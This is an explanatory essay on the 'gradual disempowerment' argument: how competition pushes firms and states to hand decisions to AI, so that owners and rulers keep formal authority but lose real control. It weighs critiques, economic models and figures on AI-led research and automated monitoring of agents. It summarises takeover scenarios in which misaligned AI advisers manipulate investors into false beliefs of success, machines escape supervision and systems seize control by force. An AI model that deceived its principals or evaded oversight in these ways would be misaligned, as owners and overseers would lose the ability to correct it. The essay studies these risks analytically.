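# Why owners and rulers may lose power to AI alongside ordinary citizens

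## What the argument claims and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture, without a sudden takeover, through many small handovers of decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), each of which seems sensible to the people who make it. Six researchers popularized the term in a paper they circulated in January 2025. Their argument bears on whether, in a world where AI does nearly all the work, elites would gain the power that ordinary citizens lose over firms and governments, or would lose power too. "Elites" here means the large owners, executives, heads of government and senior officials who now hold most power over firms and states.

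Citizens have influence over institutions partly because institutions need them. A company needs workers, who can quit or strike. A government needs taxpayers, most of whom earn their money by working, and it needs soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. These people can refuse, leave or work slowly, so a ruler who ignores them risks losing their labor and taxes, even where nobody votes. If AI systems and robots could do the same work more cheaply, that risk would matter less. A state could collect its revenue from automated firms, patrol its streets with machines and process its paperwork without clerks. Citizens might keep the right to vote, but their government would have one less reason to respect it.

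### An owner and her purchasing system

Suppose the owner of a furniture company lets an AI system run purchasing. The system compares quotes for timber and fittings, negotiates with suppliers and places the orders. The AI system is the agent because it makes the decisions, and the owner is the principal because the system makes them on her behalf. Delegation means letting the system make a choice that a human buyer used to make, whether or not anyone reviews the choice afterwards.

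The owner keeps her formal authority, the recognised right to decide. She can cancel an order, change the instructions or go back to human buyers. If every order above $50,000 needs her signature, the signature is a veto point, a place in a process where a named person or body can stop a decision. Real authority is effective control over what the company buys, and it goes to whoever has the information and the initiative (economists have a formal model of this split). The system has processed four hundred quotes, while the owner has read a one-page summary. If she signs whatever comes up because she has no basis for refusing, the system has most of the real authority.

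An owner may be happy to let an AI system make her purchasing decisions. Such a system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants, and in that case it could get her better timber for less money than she would have found herself. Misalignment is a gap between what the system pursues and what she wants, and it need not involve any drive for power. A system trained to maximise recorded savings might choose suppliers with low quotes and poor timber, and another department would later have to pay for the repairs. So whether the owner has lost anything she cares about depends on more than who makes the decision. Supporters and critics of the argument often disagree on this point.

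In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money is one example. An AI system could gain power in this sense while its owner gained some too. Bales therefore mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks separately whether humans would lose theirs.

### The six claims

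Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, revised the January paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, which published it as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. (The other four authors are Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud.) In plain words, the six claims are:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve human wants fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
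2. Two things keep these systems in line with human wants. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. The dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both of these controls weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
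4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend, so a failure in one system can worsen the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough in all of them, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, probably for good. They might even be unable to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe.

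Much of the argument relies on the dependence in the second claim, which is also its least familiar part. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard. In the furniture company, a human buyer might refuse to deal with a supplier that uses forced labour, tell a newspaper about it, or quit. Once the AI system does the buying, the company loses that source of resistance, even if the owner never thought of her buyers as a check.

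The first two claims describe the present and the next three describe mechanisms. The last is a forecast about the whole of humanity, and a reader could accept all the others and still expect the process to stop at some point. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. For example, if people control all 100 units of an economy's spending today and later control 300 units out of 10,000, they are three times as rich but control only 3 per cent of spending. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet their own basic needs. The distinction matters especially for elites, because a billionaire could suffer a severe relative loss while growing richer every year.

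Kulveit and colleagues write of the "permanent disempowerment of humanity" and make no exception for owners or politicians. The passages that come closest to arguing that these groups lose power too are about government. Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a long critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes the main one, in which politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while they ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. Humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty". He also quotes a prediction that institutions may come to treat human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". These passages describe politicians with formal authority but little real authority. They do not explain why a president with a competent and honest AI adviser would get results that the president did not want.

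Davidson found even less in the paper on why AI systems would come to own capital. Unless they do, the income from automated firms goes to the humans who own them. He accepts that citizens could lose their hold on the state, and he sees this as a real way that power concentration could happen, with a few humans holding the power that others have lost. But he finds "little argument" that everyone would lose power if AI systems were aligned. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure comes from what he calls rough notes after a couple of days' reading, so it is best read as a rough indication of his doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues nearly the opposite in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks gradual disempowerment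 happens by default even if developers align AI with its users, provided that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports disagreement over how serious the problem is, but still wants more people to work on clarifying it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that owners might drop out of their own economy predates the paper. The blogger Scott Alexander sketched it in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each replacement makes sense for profit. Then an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms instead of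 into family cars. Alexander imagined a whole economy of this kind that grows fast without serving any people.

He also doubted that it could come about. Humans start the first companies, and those companies exist to sell things to humans or to firms that do, so he reasoned that humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", though he asked in brackets whether this was right. Only accidents seemed able to break this link to humans. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that turns mining robots into steel might trade with each other indefinitely. Or there might be a hundred layers of companies between the humans and some distant mine, each straying slightly from the goals of the layer before it, until the last was far off. His one real example of an accidental loop was a small one, in which two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book about fly genetics above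 $20 million. Alexander did not expect the ascended economy to arrive anyway, because he thought superintelligence would probably come first.

Three years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for the loss in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, but that trial and error works well for goals someone can measure quickly and badly for goals such as helping a person find out what is true. He contrasts increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources. Investors in his story "own" shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Near the end of the story, military leaders may give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

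Elites lose in this story, but it gives only limited support to the later argument. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, a condition he repeated when commenters pressed him, so the investors' advisers are not loyal. His account shows how owners could keep their titles but lose control to misaligned systems that do not look dangerous. It does not cover what would happen if the advisers told the truth.

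*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, made competition central to the argument. Its fictional "production web" is an example of a risk for which no single group is responsible. Software firms sell management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, in some companies even the chief executive's. Companies that insist on human workers fall behind on cost. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way, until the group needs nothing from outside. By then "concerned and overwhelmed Board members" cannot tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The companies pursue goals copied from the behaviour of human business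 leaders, roughly a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, and eventually use up farmland and drinking water that people need.

Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps. First, AI spreads while it is useful to its users. Competition for speed then makes institutions hand over control, and people fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the closed loop of firms, which has no commercial reason to protect people, becomes harmful. They offer the story as an illustration, alongside a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people then stepped in and reversed the damage.

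Kulveit and colleagues kept the role of competition and extended the argument from firms to states and culture. They also added the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. None of these versions supposes that AI progress stops halfway, so anyone who expects a long plateau has a reason to discount all of them.

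### Three outcomes

If AI takes over most work, three outcomes are worth comparing. They could happen one after another, or different countries could end up with different ones.

Power may concentrate in a few humans. The furniture company's owner gets what she wants from her AI system, and her former buyers and carpenters cannot put pressure on her. On a national scale, almost all humans would have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours. Davidson points out that elites could reach this point without a coup, just by letting markets and competition run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the routes to catastrophe, treats concentration alone as insufficient to establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts permanence still has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation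 would fail.

Power may instead pass to AI-run institutions with human figureheads. An owner would still sign the orders and collect dividends, but would have no practical way to change what the company buys. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the political version, in which people keep voting rights and formal authority while actual power has moved to automated processes that their participation does not affect. Institutions come to treat human judgement as a slow and expensive step and remove it. Each time they do, people lose some of the skill and standing they would need to object the next time. The gradual-disempowerment argument predicts this outcome, which is the only one of the three in which elites lose power along with everyone else.

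In the remaining outcome, people keep broad influence. Citizens who no longer work still have enough income, information and political weight to change what firms and governments do, and the furniture company's owner must obey laws that they can alter. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, relies on something like this. It proposes a kind of company, the A-corp, through which AI agents would hold assets under a human owner, and it responds to the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers partly by proposing redistribution to people who lose their jobs. For other kinds of disempowerment it relies on politics, since humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people might keep those rights but doubt that the rights would still be effective.

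All three differ from a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control by outmanoeuvring people or turning on them together. Such a takeover could still interrupt any of the three, and a slow loss of control might make it easier. In the comments under his 2019 post, Christiano said he expected AI systems to take over by force soon after people lost the ability to steer, perhaps within about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that the states in between seemed unstable to him. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo things would go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, rule by figureheads would be a short stage before something else. Christiano still concentrated on that stage because he thought it included the last moments when anyone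 could have acted to prevent the catastrophe.

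## How competition pushes firms and states to hand decisions to AI

Owners and rulers can become figureheads only if they first give up decisions they are entitled to make. According to the gradual-disempowerment argument, they would do so mainly because of competition. A firm's rivals may make decisions faster or more cheaply. Governments also face rivals, but they would have reasons to delegate even without them.

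### The pressure on a firm

Suppose each purchase at the furniture company takes ten hours. A human buyer spends nine of them comparing quotes, and the owner spends one checking his choice. An AI system then learns to do the buyer's part in six minutes. A purchase now takes 66 minutes, 60 of which are the owner's check. Even an AI system that took no time would leave that hour of checking, so purchases could be at most ten times as fast as they were with the human buyer. (Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.) But if the owner stops checking, a purchase takes six minutes, and her company buys eleven times as fast as it did with her check.

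Although her check is no slower than before, it now takes up nine-tenths of the process instead of a tenth, so it has become the obvious thing to cut.

Something similar is happening to people who write software. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicts that engineers will stop writing code and only review it. If they cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it, their reviewing will slow everything else down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic has responded partly by having an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents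 on its chat site. A firm can therefore keep a review step while people do less of the reviewing.

Companies that act faster can win customers from their rivals. A furniture maker that buys timber before the price rises, for example, can sell a cheaper table. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall well behind those that give it up, perhaps so far that they can no longer compete. They also give reasons the gap might widen. A firm can copy a good AI buyer for the price of the computing, while a human buyer needs years of training. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human staff and pay social security contributions, but AI systems bring few such costs. And once people expect AI to take over a type of work, firms stop training anyone for it and students stop learning it, so an owner who wants human buyers back five years later may find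 no experienced ones to hire.

Her competitors then have to choose between copying her and losing customers to her.

### How quickly delegating firms could take over

In a hypothetical market, firms with human review hold 90 per cent of sales and grow by 5 per cent a year, while firms that delegate to AI without review hold the other 10 per cent and grow faster. The reviewing firms start with nine times the sales of the delegating firms. If the delegating firms grow at rate *d* and the reviewing firms at rate *r*, the delegating firms reach half the market after ln 9 ÷ ln((1 + *d*) ÷ (1 + *r*)) years. This takes about 24 years if the delegating firms grow by 15 per cent a year, and about 6 if they grow by 50 per cent.

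| Yearly growth of delegating firms | Years to half the market, starting from 10% | Years to half the market, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 116 | 244 |
| 15% | 24 | 51 |
| 50% | 6 | 13 |

The delegating firms would need more than a century at 7 per cent growth. The same mechanism can therefore transform an industry within a few years or make little difference in anyone's lifetime, depending on the growth gap.

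The reviewing firms in this example also keep growing. After 24 years they sell about three times as much as at the start, so their owners lose power only in relative terms. If the market stayed the same size, the same loss of market share would cut the firms' sales by more than two-fifths.

Delegation spreads much faster when firms copy each other. Suppose a tenth of the remaining reviewing business switches to delegation each year. Delegating firms that grow by 15 per cent then pass the halfway mark in the fifth year instead of the twenty-fifth. Even if delegation brought no extra growth, copying at this rate would take them past half in the sixth year. So delegation could spread quickly because managers believe it is profitable, whether or not it is. Firms that lost money by delegating might switch back later, if they could still find people to do the reviewing.

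Kulveit and colleagues assert that the growth gap will be large but do not measure it. They write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The nearest figures come from AI developers. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says that in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. The company thinks both numbers overstate the real gain.

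Those numbers also compare work done with AI to work done without it. The argument depends on how a firm that uses AI with human review compares to a rival that uses the same AI without review. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, so a firm might get most of their gain without giving up review. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how delegation to AI spreads and changes over time among the field's open research questions.

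### Where the pressure is weak

A firm with few competitors or high profits can survive being slower. If human review costs 2 per cent of revenue, a company with a 30 per cent profit margin can pay for it as long as its investors accept 28 per cent, but a company with a 1 per cent margin would make a loss. There are also few leading AI developers, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* Davidson doubts that competition among them would be strong enough to make their leaders give up control. When he tried to make the most convincing version of the argument, he assumed a more crowded world with about twenty frontier developers, several rival geopolitical blocs and hundreds of companies adapting and selling AI products.

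The delay from human review also matters less when something else is holding up the work. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, reported in September 2026 that each of its researchers was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But its supply of computing power had also grown, and it expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. A laboratory whose experiments wait a week for computer time gains almost nothing by saving an hour of human checking. Similarly, the furniture company has no use for six-minute purchasing if its timber arrives once a month.

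*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a firm can delegate the proof without trusting whoever produced it. Open-ended research is much harder to check. A draft email can be thrown away, but a financial trade or a deleted database may be impossible to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues point out that where mistakes are serious, close monitoring of an AI system can cost so much that it is cheaper to use a human. In such cases, competition would favour firms that kept people doing the work.

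Liability can have a similar effect. Suppose that letting an AI system make purchases without human review saves a company $200,000 a year but adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $30 million court judgment, perhaps because the system bought from a supplier that uses forced labour. The expected cost of the judgment is $300,000 a year, so dropping review loses money on average. This holds only if courts make the company pay. If they excuse it because the AI system made the choice, the company keeps the saving and the supplier's workers bear the harm.

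If the law requires every firm in a market to keep human review, no firm can gain an advantage by dropping it, at least where inspectors can tell a real review from a signature. Such a law works less well when foreign rivals sell in the same market under looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will keep up with the technology, and the differences between current rules for human workers and for AI already favour replacing people. Still, governments have imposed costly safety rules on many competitive industries, and those industries survived. The pressure to delegate will therefore probably vary widely between industries, and an economy could contain fully automated trading firms alongside hospitals that require a doctor to make the decision.

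### Why states delegate

Competition for market share explains little about how governments behave, because states rarely go bankrupt and rivals rarely absorb them. A tax office that takes six weeks to answer a letter does not lose its taxpayers to a faster one. Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons for governments to hand decisions to AI.

Rivalry with other states is one pressure on governments to hand decisions to AI. A government that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind governments that give more power to AI. Some military decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. If a missile will arrive in three minutes and a commander needs four to confirm the order to intercept it, waiting for his confirmation makes the defence useless. Other decisions, such as choosing a supplier of army boots, are less urgent, and a country that leaves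 them to a committee is unlikely to lose a war as a result.

Fear can drive this rivalry before delegation has helped or hurt anyone. Two governments may each hand targeting decisions to AI because they think the other is about to, and each will then see the other's move as confirmation. Firms can learn from regular market results whether delegation works, but armies rarely get such results, and a government that guessed wrong might not find out until a war. However, only a few states lead in AI, so they may find it easier to agree to slow down than thousands of firms would.

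States also have a financial reason to hand decisions to AI, even without a foreign rival. AI systems can process claims at all hours and apply a new rule in every office on the same day. They may be expensive to set up, but over time they could cost less than the officials they replace, which would appeal to a finance minister with a deficit.

Rulers may also delegate to gain control over their own staff. Officials take bribes, build up power of their own and sometimes refuse orders on principle. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems would do none of this "if successfully controlled". If they are, a president who replaces reluctant officials with obedient software gains power at the expense of the officials and the citizens they might have protected. The immediate result is power concentration, and selection plays no part in it. If control fails, the president has removed the people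 who could have refused a harmful instruction, whether it came from a person or an AI.

### Who would own the earnings

Davidson's doubt about why AI systems would come to own capital applies here too, because competition may reward an owner for handing over decisions without taking away her money. Davidson writes that he could compete by letting his AI systems earn as much as possible for him with no oversight. A rival who let AI systems keep their earnings would gain no obvious advantage. The growth arithmetic above therefore shows, at most, how decisions might pass from people to AI, not that property would pass to AI as well.

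Davidson sees two ways to fill this gap. Law or custom might let AI systems earn wages and keep them. Or slightly misaligned systems might make more and more decisions about production and spending on people's behalf, and serve them badly. Neither requires the owner to sign anything away, and in the second case she would still hold legal title to everything.

Ely and Szentes, two economists, present a formal model close to that second possibility in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce output, and firms choose how much electricity to use. Software in each machine divides its output between goods for people and new machines. People own all the firms and electricity. Each machine lasts one round of production, so the best arrangement is for every machine to make one replacement and turn the rest of its output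 into goods for people.

Suppose a small copying error produces software that makes each machine build slightly more than one new machine. Machines with this software multiply faster than the others. If buyers could read the software perfectly, ordinary market prices would protect people, because buyers would pay less for these machines, firms would use fewer of them and the error would die out.

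The result changes if buyers can judge a machine only by an imperfect measure of what it produces. Small deviations are then hard to detect, and as they get smaller, buyers' ability to penalise them shrinks much faster than the advantage they give in copying. If, for example, the penalty shrinks with the square of the deviation, a deviation a tenth as large keeps a tenth of the copying advantage but faces only a hundredth of the penalty. Small enough deviations therefore always spread. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect measure, however precise. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines, and people consume nothing even though they still own everything.

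This is the clearest mathematical case that ownership might not protect owners, but it depends on strong assumptions. Firms in the model take prices as given, and no government or group of owners can act together. The result shows which outcome is stable but not how long the change would take. Real owners would notice food and housing becoming scarce long before either ran out, and they could stop buying the machines, inspect the software or pass a law. The model also assumes a small amount of misalignment, so its conclusion does not follow if AI systems do what their owners want.

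Other critics reject the comparison with evolution. They argue that people decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed, and can choose obedient ones. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) defends this view against the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection favours AI over humans, but accepts that AI could be a grave danger if it escaped human supervision. However, farmers can select only for traits they notice, which is the difficulty Ely and Szentes identify. The comparison with breeding also assumes that people do the choosing, but in the companies that build AI, the current system already does a growing share of the work of making the next one.

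### How far delegation has gone

Use of AI is much easier to count than the transfer of decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. That figure includes people who ask a chatbot to polish a letter but still make every decision about it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of business uses of its models through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, compared with about half of uses on its chat site. The 77 per cent figure measures how often companies hand over tasks, but a company that has Claude fill in its invoices may still have a manager decide which ones to pay.

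Software now makes some management decisions that human supervisors used to make. In ride-hailing and logistics, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, algorithms assign jobs to workers, put the jobs in order, set performance measures and enforce standards of behaviour. But owners still choose the company's goals. Kulveit and colleagues judged in early 2025 that people still guided most economic activity, and that automated systems made only a small number of choices in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation.

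The most detailed figures come from AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to track how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

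By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The company based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

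People still largely choose which problems deserve attention, so the word "leads" can be misleading here. A researcher who tells Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing has chosen the problem and can reject the answer, though Claude has much of the real authority over the method.

Supervision has become largely automatic at this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the company analysed that month. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Engineers also watch over the agents they have set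 to work, so these 50 transcripts are only part of the human supervision, but nobody could read everything the agents do.

Claude's share of the code has risen even further than its share of leadership. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But the company reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at writing code. In one of its research projects, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The result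 also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

There are early signs that judgement may follow. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. The rise suggests that the gap in judgement between Claude and the researchers is closing, but it does not show that Claude's judgement is better, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

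Ordinary users are giving up some checks as well. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that from 14 August the default setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would let an automated classifier approve most actions instead of asking the user each time. How much people delegate to an AI system can still differ greatly from what it can do. The website Ftrain quotes an earlier Anthropic study in which 99.9 per cent of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, at a time when, according to tests, a Claude model could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is running time and the other is task difficulty, but they are a reason not to use a capability test to infer how much people delegate.

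Almost all the evidence on AI development comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D work, but accepts that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). If the Claude model used as judge overrates Claude's work, the 26 per cent is too high. The rise in the figure since February is harder to dismiss, unless the judge or the records it used changed over the same months. AI companies also have unusually skilled staff, early access to the best models and work that is easy to do on a computer, so their figures are a poor guide to a bank or a ministry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,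 2026) proposes broader measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether oversight keeps pace with automation.

In an early outside check, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated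 research.

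## When a final say still controls anything

The owner of the furniture company can refuse any order that her AI system proposes. This right gives her control only if she can tell a good order from a bad one and can bear the consequences of refusing. Two economists studied this problem for human subordinates in the 1990s, and most of their model also applies to AI.

### How an owner can keep every right and lose control

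Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) describes a principal and an agent who must choose among several projects. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be a disaster, so both people investigate rather than pick blindly. With probability *E*, the principal learns what every project is worth and picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If she learns nothing, she depends on the agent, who learns the projects' values with probability *e*. If he is informed, he recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it because she expects it to be better for her than no project.

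The agent therefore decides whenever he is informed and she is not. The probability of this, (1 − *E*)*e*, is his real authority.

Let *B* be the value to the principal of her favourite project. Congruence, written α, is the share of *B* that she can expect from the agent's choice. If α is 1, they want the same thing. Her expected payoff is then

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

This is a gross payoff. Aghion and Tirole also subtract the cost of the time and effort she spends on learning.

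Suppose the furniture company's owner understands 60 per cent of purchases well enough to choose for herself, and her human buyer understands half of them. She then switches to an AI system that understands 95 per cent. She stops following the timber market and soon understands only 5 per cent. Later the system's choices get worse for her, perhaps because it keeps choosing low quotes after the cheap suppliers' quality has dropped.

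| Purchasing arrangement | *E* | *e* | α | Agent's real authority | Owner's gross payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human buyer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.76*B* |
| AI system | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.77*B* |
| AI system, after its choices get worse | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.41*B* |
| The same, after the owner relearns the business | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.75*B* |

Delegating benefits the owner at first, because the gross payoff rises slightly and she saves most of the time she used to spend on learning. When α falls to 0.4, she gets only 0.41*B*, although her right to refuse orders has not changed. The old arrangement would have given her 0.68*B* even if the human buyer's choices had become just as bad, and 0.76*B* if they had not.

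How much this hurts her depends on whether she can rebuild *E*. If she gets it back to 0.6, she earns 0.75*B* even though the system still serves her badly, because she makes most of the decisions herself. In that case, the loss lasts a few months. If she can no longer learn enough to judge a purchase, the loss continues for as long as the system's choices stay bad.

A sensible owner might let *E* fall so far because, in the model, a little more knowledge is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Her knowledge helps only when the agent would not have chosen well without her. It is worth 0.60*B* with the human buyer but only 0.24*B* with the AI system, so a better and more trustworthy agent gives her less reason to check. If she has more agents to supervise, she checks each one even less. If the cost of learning rises with the square of the total amount she tries to learn, and 0.6 was the right amount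 with one human buyer, she would choose an *E* of 0.24 with one AI system and about 0.05 for each of five.

After α falls to 0.4, knowledge is worth 0.62*B*, slightly more than it was with the human buyer. An owner with one AI system would go back to checking as much as she used to. An owner with five would raise *E* only to about 0.12 for each and earn 0.46*B* from it. Both would first have to notice that something had gone wrong.

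Aghion and Tirole also find that leaving people alone has an advantage. A human buyer whose boss rarely overrules him has more reason to investigate, so he brings her better proposals. An AI system presumably doesn't need this encouragement, so its owner has one less reason to avoid checking it.

A low *E* is nothing new. Aghion and Tirole begin with shareholders who have little control over their board and a president who really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Such people can still steer an organisation if they can examine any decision they choose closely and tell when results are getting worse. Suppose the owner picks 20 of the system's 400 orders at random and studies them properly. If three in ten orders are bad, the chance that all 20 look fine is less than one in a thousand. But if only one in a hundred is bad, that chance is about 82 per cent. Spot checks will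 probably reveal a general decline but can easily miss rare, serious mistakes. They don't help at all if she can no longer recognise a bad order.

### Four conditions for a working veto

The model implies four conditions for a working veto. The first is *E*, since the person with the veto has to know what the decision involves.

The principal also needs time to investigate. In one version of the model, she starts only when the agent's proposal arrives, and each day of delay costs her a day's profit. The sooner the product will be out of date, the less she investigates before approving it. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking.

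The principal also needs a usable alternative. In the model, an informed principal can always carry out her own favourite project instead. Without that option, refusing would leave her with nothing, so she would do better to accept the agent's choice as long as it was worth anything to her.

Finally, she must be able to bear the cost of refusing. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can reverse a decision only after work has begun, and must pay to do so. In the furniture example with α at 0.4, overruling the system gains the owner 0.6*B* on average. If cancelling contracts and closing the production line would cost her 0.7*B*, she lets the order stand even though she knows it is bad.

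A veto fails if any one of the four conditions is missing. For example, an owner with perfect knowledge but no other supplier has no more control than an owner who knows nothing.

### Knowing what the decision involves

The best recent evidence comes from software, where companies log who reviewed each change. To change a program, a programmer submits a "pull request", and a colleague normally reads it and comments before the change goes in.

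In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code reviews in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, another person still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest.

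Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code. If the amount of code nearly tripled while reviewers wrote the same number of comments, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. So the decline may reflect the same amount of human attention spread over more code, rather than carelessness. Comments are also a rough measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them.

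The accounts that submitted the most changes had the smallest share reviewed by people. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts with at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter, which suggests that automated tools were submitting them. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent in the later period, though the drop was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

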